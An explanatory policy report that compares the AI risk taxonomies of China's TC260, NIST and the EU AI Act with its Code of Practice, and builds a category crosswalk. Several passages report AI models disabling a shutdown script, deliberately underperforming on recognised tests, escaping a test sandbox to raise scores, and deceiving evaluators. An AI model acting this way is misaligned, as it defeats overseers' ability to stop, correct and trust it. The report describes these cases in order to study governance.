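# Comparing Chinese, US and EU lists of AI risks to find common ground

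## The three official lists and what each contains

Governments, standards bodies and companies publish lists of the harms they expect artificial intelligence to cause. A list that sorts these harms into categories, usually a few broad classes divided into narrower ones, is called a risk taxonomy. China, the United States and the European Union each have at least one official risk taxonomy for AI. Someone preparing talks between them, or drafting a technical standard for all of them to adopt, will want to know which risks all three recognise. The usual way to find out is to make a crosswalk, a table that matches each category in one document with those in another that cover the same subject. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, has made crosswalks between its AI guidance and documents from Japan and Singapore.

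Some risks are easy to match across the lists. For example, Chinese officials use "hallucination" and NIST uses "confabulation" for false content that a model presents as true. Other risks take judgement to match, because the compilers were variously looking at a trained model, a product built on it, a company's conduct, or a whole society.

*AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, the month Xi Jinping visited the White House. Shortly before the visit, Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI policy, said that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Beijing and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reported his remark and noted that President Trump had just called fears of extinction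 from AI a "hoax". Amodei does not speak for Washington, so finding out whether the governments share common ground requires reading the texts they issued.

### China: the AI Safety Governance Framework

The Chinese list comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes standards and guidance under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 has issued three editions of its framework, each during the national Cybersecurity Week in September, most recently the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). State research centres, institutes and companies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of 14 September.

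The official PDF contains the Chinese text followed by an English version, so a crosswalk need not rely on a third-party translation. Checking the Chinese is still useful, because the same Chinese word for a type of risk (衍生, *yansheng*) appears as "secondary" in one heading on the English contents page and "derivative" in another.

The framework is voluntary, so no company breaks the law by ignoring it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the first edition as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the third edition is a benchmark regulators may follow when they oversee companies, according to English excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).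 This gives the framework more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests, though how much more depends on how regulators use it.

TC260 divides risks by where they arise. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the technology. Application risks come from people using it wrongly, carelessly or maliciously. Derivative risks are effects on social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility of AI escaping human control.

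The inherent class has four categories with seventeen entries between them:

- Models: hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks (inputs that carry hidden malicious instructions), and behaviour that departs from what the developer expected.
- Algorithms: poor explainability, bias and discrimination, and weak robustness.
- Data: improper content, unclear origin, bad labelling, deliberate poisoning, unlawful handling of personal data, false statements about individuals, and defects in synthetic data.
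- Computing facilities and running environment: insecure chips and computing networks, flawed software components, and interrupted supply chains.

Several of these entries cover more than their labels suggest. In the entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 faults closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot patch every copy. The supply-chain entry describes "certain countries" using technological monopoly and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and tools, which is a complaint about American policy. Two other entries, on injection attacks and on training data, include the output of "illegal information" among the harms, and the laws on what people may say differ a good deal between China, the EU and the US.

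The entry on unexpected behaviour covers problems also studied in Western research on misaligned AI. TC260 describes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports. In one, a model ordered to shut down disabled the shutdown script and kept working. In another, models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse. Other models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores.

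The application class is the longest of the three. It starts with agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. TC260 lists four ways an agent can go wrong. Someone may hijack its credentials or give it too many permissions; its planning may drift from what the user meant; the tools it calls may return poisoned data; and its memory may become corrupted or leak. The next category is embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. It covers faulty sensing, physical accidents, harm in close contact with people (including emotional dependence) and failures that spread through a group of machines. The cybersecurity category then covers the spread of attack skills to people who lack training, defences that fall behind, and agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

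TC260's framework covers control over AI in several places. It lists deception and refusal to shut down as inherent risks of a model, an attack an agent starts on its own as an application risk, and AI's escape from human control as a derivative risk. Preventing loss of control is also one of its five governing principles. In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

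The framework has changed enough in two years that a comparison made with one edition does not hold for the next. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, and SESEC (2025), a European standards-liaison project in China, has reprinted its official English text. That version had two classes, inherent risks and application risks, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Geopolitechs counts three, which does not fit the headings of the text. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 kept the overall structure, refined the classification and introduced principles for grading risks. Wen also dates the attention to derivative risks, such as effects on employment and ethics, to version 2.0.

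China's 2024 text already had an entry on AI lowering the skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and another on AI becoming uncontrollable in future, so official Chinese concern about catastrophic risk dates back to at least 2024. Version 2.0 gives these risks more space and detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes 2.0 as a significant evolution, with new coverage of labour markets and of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though "expanded" would be more exact than "new" for the weapons.

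Version 3.0 gives agents and embodied AI their own categories. Wen says this is because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions in software now have effects in the physical world. The longest of the three appendices, about nine pages in the Chinese text, covers managing the risks of agents. Another contains the grading principles. TC260 wants developers and regulators to grade a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and then match the countermeasure to the grade.

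According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state-media report, version 3.0 stresses this matching more than earlier editions did. The report quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, as saying that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails was still missing. Regulators have also drafted a standard that grades AI applications on five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", with each application assigned the strictest level that fits it. As China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* describes, the draft sorts risks into five domains that differ from the framework's categories, so China has more than one official way of classifying AI risks.

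### United States: the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary and is mostly a procedure, with four functions for organisations that build or use AI: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (work out the context and who might be harmed), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to treat first, and treat them). NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, with "ecosystems" including the financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment. The AI RMF has no list of hazards comparable to the Chinese one, so a crosswalk that uses it alone compares a list with a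 method.

The list is in a companion document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) of July 2024, which applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images, code and the like. NIST names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or design tools for such weapons.
- Confabulation: false content, confidently stated.
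- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: output that incites or recommends violence, self-harm or crime.
- Data privacy: leaks and unauthorised use of personal data, including the re-identification of people in anonymous data.
- Environmental impacts: the energy and other resources that training and running models consume.
- Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, uneven performance across groups and languages, and output that grows too uniform.
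- Human-AI configuration: people who trust the system too much, shun it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it.
- Information integrity: cheaper and more convincing misinformation and disinformation.
- Information security: lower barriers to hacking, and also new openings for attacks on the AI system itself.
- Intellectual property: output that copies protected works or exposes trade secrets.
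- Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content: sexual images of children, for example, or of adults without their consent.
- Value chain and component integration: data, models and software from third parties whose origin or quality nobody has checked properly.

NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, without ranking them. The list has no broader categories, though a short passage in the Profile groups the risks under technical failure, human misuse and wider societal effects, with data privacy in all three. Loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is not one of the twelve.

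Part of the American list may not last. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The instruction mentions only the AI RMF, but if it were extended to the Profile, it would affect at least information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, which make up a quarter of the list. Negotiators should therefore be cautious about building a common position on any of these three risks.

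A successor to the AI RMF might also be hard to recognise by its title. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and their countermeasures as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report. The 2025 edition had the same title but a number in NIST's AI series. Anyone making a crosswalk should check for a revised risk framework under both "AI" and "SI" on the day of use, and write "January 2023" beside every AI RMF entry that comes from the original edition. The draft taxonomy is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It has a new index of attacks on agents, so it could add detail on agents to the American side, but it does not replace the list of twelve.

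### European Union: systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The EU's list is the shortest and is tied to a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products people use, and for general-purpose AI models, which are the trained networks that developers build into many such products. It applies the concept of systemic risk only to the models.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain,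 from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers. The definition therefore excludes a serious harm that any small model could cause just as easily.

Capability is hard to measure, so the legislators added a presumption based on training computation. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Developers of qualifying models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

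The Act does not enumerate the systemic risks in its articles. For an operative list one turns to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation and which came out in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security specifies four:

- CBRN: the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials substantially easier or worse.
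- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Among the possible sources the drafters name are deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to having its goals changed.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

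Companies that sign the chapter must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, such as risks to fundamental rights, and treat any they find in the same way. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

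The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models they run on. The pyramid of risk levels described in many summaries of the Act applies to systems, and a system's level depends mainly on what it is for. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, may go on the market if their providers meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. One company can face both sets of rules. If a recruitment tool runs on a very large model, the tool is a high-risk system and the model may carry systemic risk, with different duties for each.

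The word "systemic" means something different in each list, so matching the lists by their labels can mislead. The EU uses it to mark the most capable models. NIST uses it, in the passage that regroups its twelve risks, for effects on society and ecosystems, such as energy use. TC260 uses it for the risk that the failure of a single robot or vehicle spreads through a connected group of machines.

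### The texts side by side

| Text | Date | Author | Legal force | Object | Principle of division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | TC260 | Guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark | Models, data, computing facilities, applications and their effects on society | Where the risk arises |
| AI RMF | January 2023 | NIST | Voluntary | AI systems and the organisations that build or use them | Who or what suffers the harm |
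| Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | NIST | Voluntary | Generative models and systems, and their uses | None (alphabetical list) |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 2024 | EU Parliament and Council | Binding; enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 | The most capable general-purpose models | A threshold of capability, impact and spread |
| AI Act, tiers for AI systems | 2024 | EU Parliament and Council | Binding | AI systems | Practice or intended use |
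| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | Independent experts convened by the Commission | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | The most capable general-purpose models | Kind of severe harm |

The object column explains many of the gaps that a simple side-by-side comparison would show. Hallucination is in the Chinese and American lists but not among the Code's four risks, because the Code's list is limited to severe, large-scale harms from a few very large models. The Act deals with inaccuracy separately, in its requirements for high-risk systems, so the omission doesn't show that Europeans worry less about false output. An empty cell can mean that a government rejects a concern, that it put the concern in another document, or that the text predates the problem. The Generative AI Profile, for example, dates from July 2024, before agents that carry out long tasks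 came into wide use.

The lists are also hard to compare because they divide risks differently. TC260 sorts risks by origin and the Code sorts them by kind of harm, so a single European risk can have counterparts in several Chinese classes. The number of "shared" categories then depends on whose categories one counts. For example, if three of the Code's four risks each matched a different one of NIST's twelve, the overlap would be 75 per cent of the European list but 25 per cent of the American one.

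## Putting the lists on one scale: what the coding studies found

Researchers recode all the texts into one common set of categories to avoid depending on any one government's. They can build this set from the policy texts themselves or use an existing scheme.

Deriving categories from the texts preserves what is distinctive in each. If only Chinese rules warn against "disrupting social order", that becomes a category, and the comparison shows that no one else has it. But the categories then depend on which documents were included, and next year's documents may not fit them. Researchers can apply a ready-made scheme to new documents immediately, but its designers decided in advance which distinctions matter, so a risk they overlooked ends up in a vague category or is left out.

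Two studies have compared government texts, one with each of these methods, and a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offers a scale for repeating the comparison. Both studies used texts from mid-2024 or earlier, so their results don't cover what the governments have written since.

### Categories built from the texts

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built their categories from the text of eight government policies and 16 company policies. They read the policies line by line and did not use language models, in case a model invented something. The EU policies were the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. The only US policy was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The five Chinese policies were rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and ethics reviews, plus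 a TC260 document on security requirements for generative AI. The company policies came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu.

One of their examples shows the procedure. OpenAI forbade customers to give tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbade the unlicensed practice of any profession. The team treated these as largely the same risk, but gave separate entries to accounting and government services, which only Google named. It grouped all of these under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which it placed under "operational misuses", within "system and operational risks". Repeating this for every passage produced 4 categories at the top level, 16 at the second, 45 at the third and 314 at the fourth.

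Combinations inflate the total of 314 categories, making up 42 per cent of it. For privacy, the team paired each kind of violation with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories. Pairing discriminatory acts with 20 protected characteristics gave another 60. The third level is better for comparing governments, and the team used it.

The choice of documents also shaped the result. The team wanted prohibitions, so they left out AI companies' policies on when a model would be too dangerous to release. Of the 45 categories, the closest to loss of control is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which is about AI running things like power grids, air traffic control and nuclear facilities, not about a model that resists being shut down.

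### How many categories the three governments share

At the third level, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues found 23 categories in the EU texts and 23 in the Chinese ones. For the US, their paper gives 20 in a figure caption but 16 in the text. Only 7 of the 23 EU categories are based on mandatory requirements in the AI Act, and many of the others come from its recitals, the non-binding paragraphs that explain what a law is for.

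Some of the same researchers then turned the taxonomy into a safety test for language models. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 20 for the US, which makes 20 the more likely figure. However, it counts 11 categories that the AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable, while the earlier paper counts 7.

The number of categories common to all three governments is also unclear. Both papers give it as seven, but the first then names ten categories and the second has a numbered list of eight.

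| Third-level category | Named in AIR 2024 | Listed in AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision-making | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous unsafe operation of systems | Yes | Yes |
| Advice in heavily regulated industries | Yes | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised privacy violations | Yes | Yes |
| Types of sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
| Discriminatory activities | Yes | Yes |
| Protected characteristics | No | Yes |
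| Unfair market practices | Yes | No |
| Violating specific types of rights | Yes | No |
| Other unlawful or criminal activities | Yes | No |

Seven categories are on both lists, which may be where the figure of "seven shared risks" came from. Neither paper explains the figure and the count is unsettled, so anyone who cites it should at least name the seven.

It matters whether the answer is seven or ten, as a rough check shows. (The arithmetic is the present author's and is in neither paper.) Suppose each government had picked its categories blindly from the 45, with 23 picks for the EU, 20 for the US and 23 for China, and no influence of one on another. The expected number of categories that all three pick is then

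23 × 20 × 23 / 45² ≈ 5.2

If categories were picked at random, the lists would share seven or more about 22 per cent of the time, eight or more about 9 per cent, and ten or more only about 0.6 per cent. An overlap of seven is therefore unremarkable, but ten would be hard to explain by chance.

Governments don't choose risks at random, and the check doesn't show that the EU and China both regulate privacy by accident. It concerns only the size of the count, and it suggests that a count of seven cannot support the "global consensus" that Zeng, Klyman and colleagues see in it. The benchmark of 5.2 is also uncertain, because some of the 45 categories come from company policies alone. With a pool of 35 categories, the same formula gives 8.6.

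The team also found agreement on specific risks, which is better evidence than the count. Within automated decision-making, for example, all three governments are concerned about biased algorithms, missing human oversight and wrong decisions. But the team warns that policies can agree on a broad heading and still differ on everything under it. Every company in the study prohibits harassment, but none names more than six of the 11 kinds of harassment in the taxonomy.

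The taxonomy also identifies risks that only one government mentions. In these texts, only the EU addressed AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation, and only the US addressed harm to workers' rights and job quality. The Chinese rules included "disrupting social order", and the only companies whose policies did so were DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese.

The benchmark measures how often models refuse risky requests across the 314 categories. Zeng, Yang and colleagues used language models to draft 5,694 requests, had people revise them, and put them to 22 models. GPT-4o judged whether each model had refused, and its judgements agreed closely with human graders' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Refusal rates ran from 15 per cent for DBRX Instruct to 89 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet. The models refused least often when asked for legal,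 medical or similar professional advice, a category on both lists of shared risks.

The models tested date from 2024, and refusal is a poor measure of compliance. The AI Act allows AI in credit scoring if the provider meets its requirements, so the EU would not necessarily object to a model helping a bank assess a loan. The results still show that a topic can appear in all three governments' texts and have little effect on how models behave.

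### When a shared word is not a shared concern

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese and US documents but left out the EU. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the US, and read them in the original languages. They took 430 quotations from these, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and sorted them with an existing scheme from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The scheme was meant for labelling whole documents, so they adapted it to single passages. They also added a category for "dangerous capabilities", such as help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and self-replication.

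They then rated how far the two countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" means most or all of the material shows the same understanding, "moderate" means there is some common ground but also clear differences, and "weak" means most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
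| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two countries agree more about risks than about what to do about them. This is useful to know before a negotiation, but the ratings are matters of judgement. Two authors rated each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, and an editor checked samples of the coding. But the team did not calculate inter-coder reliability, a measure of how often people working separately assign the same label, so we don't know how many of the ratings another team would reproduce.

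The mix of sources also differs between the two countries. Thirteen of the Chinese documents come from companies, compared with three of the American ones, and 161 of the 189 American quotations come from the executive branch. Some of the differences this study finds between China and the US may therefore be differences between companies and officials.

The reasons behind a rating are often more informative than the rating. Agreement on reliability is rated strong because NIST and China's industry ministry both describe it in much the same way, as a system doing what it is supposed to do. Agreement on interpretability is only moderate because American texts treat it more as something that governance can improve, while Chinese texts treat it more as a built-in problem of opaque algorithms. Both sides worry about bias over race, sex and religion, but the Chinese developer Baichuan concedes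 that its model may miss biases that matter outside China.

The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities combines very different levels of agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement about CBRN weapons, but little Chinese discussion of AI persuasion as a danger. Americans also wrote far more than Chinese writers about models that copy themselves or evade human control, so the overall rating is almost no help to someone planning talks on loss of control.

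Privacy accounts for two of the shared categories in AIR 2024, yet it is the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues rate the common ground as weak. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. The AIR 2024 team recorded whether a government's texts mention a risk, and all three governments mention the misuse of personal data. Siddiqui and colleagues assessed whether two governments understand the risk alike and stress the same parts of it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) note in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to a person's freedom from government surveillance.

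Still, the weak rating is little evidence that Beijing and Washington see privacy differently. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate overlaps, so they don't explain the rating. The documents they studied also don't include China's Personal Information Protection Law, the first place to look for Chinese thinking on privacy.

### A scale from outside the three governments

Slattery and colleagues maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT. Its categories come from published research and reports in general, so using them doesn't make one government's list the standard for the other two.

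The team's initial search returned 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool ranked them by likely relevance, and the reviewers screened 7,945 before stopping because they were no longer finding relevant documents. After following up citations and asking experts, they had 43 documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. Later recommendations added 31 more. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks. The latest numbered release, Version 4, came out in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The team's March 2026 paper counts 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

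To classify the risks, Slattery and colleagues combined the two approaches. They sorted the risks into a published taxonomy, changed its categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the taxonomy needed no more changes. They produced two taxonomies because some authors classify risks by cause and others by harm.

- The causal taxonomy asks who or what brings the harm about (a person, an AI system, or something mixed or unclear), whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment.
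- The domain taxonomy has seven domains with 24 subdomains between them. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

It helps to code risks by both domain and cause. TC260 warns of agents that start a cyberattack on their own, while the Code of Practice covers models that enable people to carry one out. A domain code alone could put both under cyberattacks, but the causal code separates them because an AI system acts in one case and a person in the other.

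The scale is too coarse in places. For example, it puts cyberattacks and CBRN weapons in the same subdomain, though the Code of Practice and NIST both separate them. That subdomain is numbered 4.2 in the team's 2026 paper but 4.3 on the project's website (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*), so a crosswalk should cite subdomains by name.

Other weaknesses are more serious. The team searched only for documents in English, which is a problem for a scale meant to treat China fairly, although Version 4 added an English-language framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would apply the categories the same way. The database also has no information on how likely or severe the risks are.

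Above all, the repository counts what authors write about, and a risk can be common in the literature without any government recognising it. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7 per cent of documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3 per cent cover the welfare of AI systems. The repository can supply the rows of a crosswalk, but the entries have to come from the official texts.

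Researchers at MIT and CSET are trying to fill in such a table automatically. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they mapped more than 1,000 AGORA documents to the MIT taxonomies using language models, which the AIR 2024 team avoided. In an earlier pilot, CSET and MIT compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the results indicative while a fuller validation is under way. Most of the AGORA documents are American, so the map cannot yet show which risks China or the EU neglects.

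### What has dated since 2024

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. This seriously weakens AIR 2024's comparison, because the order was its only American document. Every American entry, and so every overlap among China, the US and the EU, comes from a text that is no longer in force.

The study by Siddiqui and colleagues has lasted better, at least in part. Its American evidence on transparency, reliability, robustness and interpretability comes mostly from NIST's AI RMF, which still stands. Its findings on bias, dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity depend more on the order. The researchers finished their work before the order was rescinded. They later added an argument that much of American policy, including chip export controls, work on technical standards and some willingness to talk to Beijing, carries over between administrations. That may well be true,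 but it doesn't show that the US government still recognises the same list of risks.

Neither study covers the texts that matter most now. AIR 2024 came out in June 2024, a month before the final Generative AI Profile, three months before the first TC260 framework and a year before the Code of Practice. Siddiqui and colleagues stopped collecting documents in April 2024.

Weapons are the clearest omission from the AIR 2024 team's list of shared categories, appearing in neither version. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that TC260 had mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard but removed the mention in a later draft. All three official lists now include this risk.

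## Matching the current lists category by category

The table below compares Framework 3.0 with NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules, read together with the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. Its nine rows cover the severe risks that dominate diplomatic talks, the everyday harms that regulators have dealt with for longer, and two topics (social order and agents) on which the lists probably differ.

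### The coding rule

Each cell has one of three marks:

- **Named category**: the risk has its own heading or numbered entry in the part of the text that classifies risks.
- **Mentioned in the text**: the drafters refer to the harm, or to a property of AI that causes it, but give it no entry of its own.
- **Absent**: neither of these.

Recommending a countermeasure doesn't by itself count as mentioning a risk. NIST's AI RMF, for example, recommends being able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly, but that is ordinary engineering advice and doesn't show that the drafters were thinking of a system that resists shutdown. Each clause can support only one row. Otherwise, TC260's entry on agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative could fill the rows for cyberattack, loss of control and agents.

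In the EU column, only the Code's four specified risks count as named. Risks that count as mentioned come from three places. Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risk. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists model properties that can lead to systemic risk, such as a tendency to hallucinate. Appendix 1.1 sets out the broad types of risk that signatories must consider. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the examples in Appendix 1.1 range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

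Three of the Chinese cells have an asterisk because their clause comes from the 2024 or 2025 edition. TC260 writes that it based version 3.0 on those editions and kept their core logic, so the entries are very likely still in version 3.0. Anyone who uses these cells in a negotiation should instead cite the current clause in section 2.2 or 2.3 of version 3.0.

### The crosswalk

| Risk | China: Framework 3.0 | US: Generative AI Profile | EU: systemic-risk rules and Code |
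|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named* (version 1.0, 3.2.2(c); also in 2.0) | Named (2.1) | Named (Code, App. 1.4) |
| Cyberattack | Named (2.2.3) | Named (2.9) | Named (Code, App. 1.4) |
| Loss of control | Named (2.1.1(d); also principle 1.5) | Absent | Named (Code, App. 1.4) |
| Manipulation and false information | Named (2.1.1(a)) | Named (2.2 and 2.8) | Named (Code, App. 1.4) |
| Discrimination | Named (2.1.2(b)) | Named (2.6) | Mentioned (Code, App. 1.1; Recital 110) |
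| Privacy | Named (2.1.3(e)) | Named (2.4) | Mentioned (Code, App. 1.1; Recital 110) |
| Jobs and environment | Named* (version 2.0, derivative risks); environment also mentioned in 3.0, opening of section 2 | Named (2.5, environment only) | Mentioned (Code, App. 1.1, environment only) |
| Political content and social order | Named* (version 1.0, 3.2.1(a) and 3.2.4(b)) | Absent | Mentioned (Code, App. 1.1, democratic processes) |
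| Autonomous agents | Named (2.2.1) | Absent | Mentioned (Code, App. 1.3, autonomy and tool use) |

Under a strict rule, a row is a three-way match only if all three texts name the risk. Three of the nine rows pass: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, and manipulation and false information. Under a loose rule, where a mention is enough, six rows pass: those three plus discrimination, privacy, and jobs and environment.

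The other three rows fail under both rules because the American cell is empty in each. The Profile's age probably explains the gap for agents and part of the gap for loss of control.

### CBRN weapons

The three texts are closest on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 2024 edition of the Chinese framework, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists the risk that AI will make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles". NIST lists easier access to "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" for CBRN weapons, and the Code lists models "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

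All three texts describe how a model can help a person build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon that they could not have built alone. Their scope differs slightly. TC260's 2024 entry includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons. The Code also covers accidents and cases where a model helps someone already capable carry out a more destructive attack. NIST widened its category while drafting. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) addressed a version called "CBRN Information", and the final title added "or Capabilities", which brings in design tools as well as facts. A negotiator could draft one sentence on non-experts and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that fits all three texts.

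The asterisk matters because without the Chinese cell, the strict count would fall from three to two. There are good reasons to think the entry is still in version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer found misuse for CBRN weapons in version 2.0. In the opening of its principles for version 3.0, TC260 calls for work on agreed norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI (灾难性风险). Four days before version 3.0 came out, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks involving AI and biology.

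### Loss of control

China and the EU both name loss of control as a risk. The Code uses that phrase. TC260's entry 2.1.1(d) has a milder-sounding title, "behaviour that deviates from expectations", but it covers deception and refusal of instructions. In the box beside the entry, TC260 says that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI. The heading of principle 1.5 uses the Chinese term for loss of control (失控), and the principle ends with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times.

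Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives the Chinese term for "loss of control" two senses: a thing stops working as rules or people intend, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Entry 2.1.1(d) fits the first sense and the principle fits the second, so both can be coded as loss of control, although a stricter coder might not count an unexpected action by a model.

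The American cell is empty, possibly because NIST limited the Profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. In July 2024 there was little experimental evidence of models resisting control. The best-known tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown script date from 2025.

But NIST did not apply this limit evenly. Its entry on CBRN weapons begins with "In the future" and cites research in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine. If NIST had excluded risks just because the evidence was weak, it would have had difficulty including CBRN weapons.

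NIST also knew about the problem of control. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which commissioned the Profile, listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities of advanced models. NIST's April 2024 draft mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in its definition of "human-AI configuration", but the final version dropped both. So the evidence limit probably explains part of the omission, but it can't explain all of it. It also gives little reason to leave the risk out of a future edition, since the evidence missing in 2024 now exists.

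### What changes if California counts

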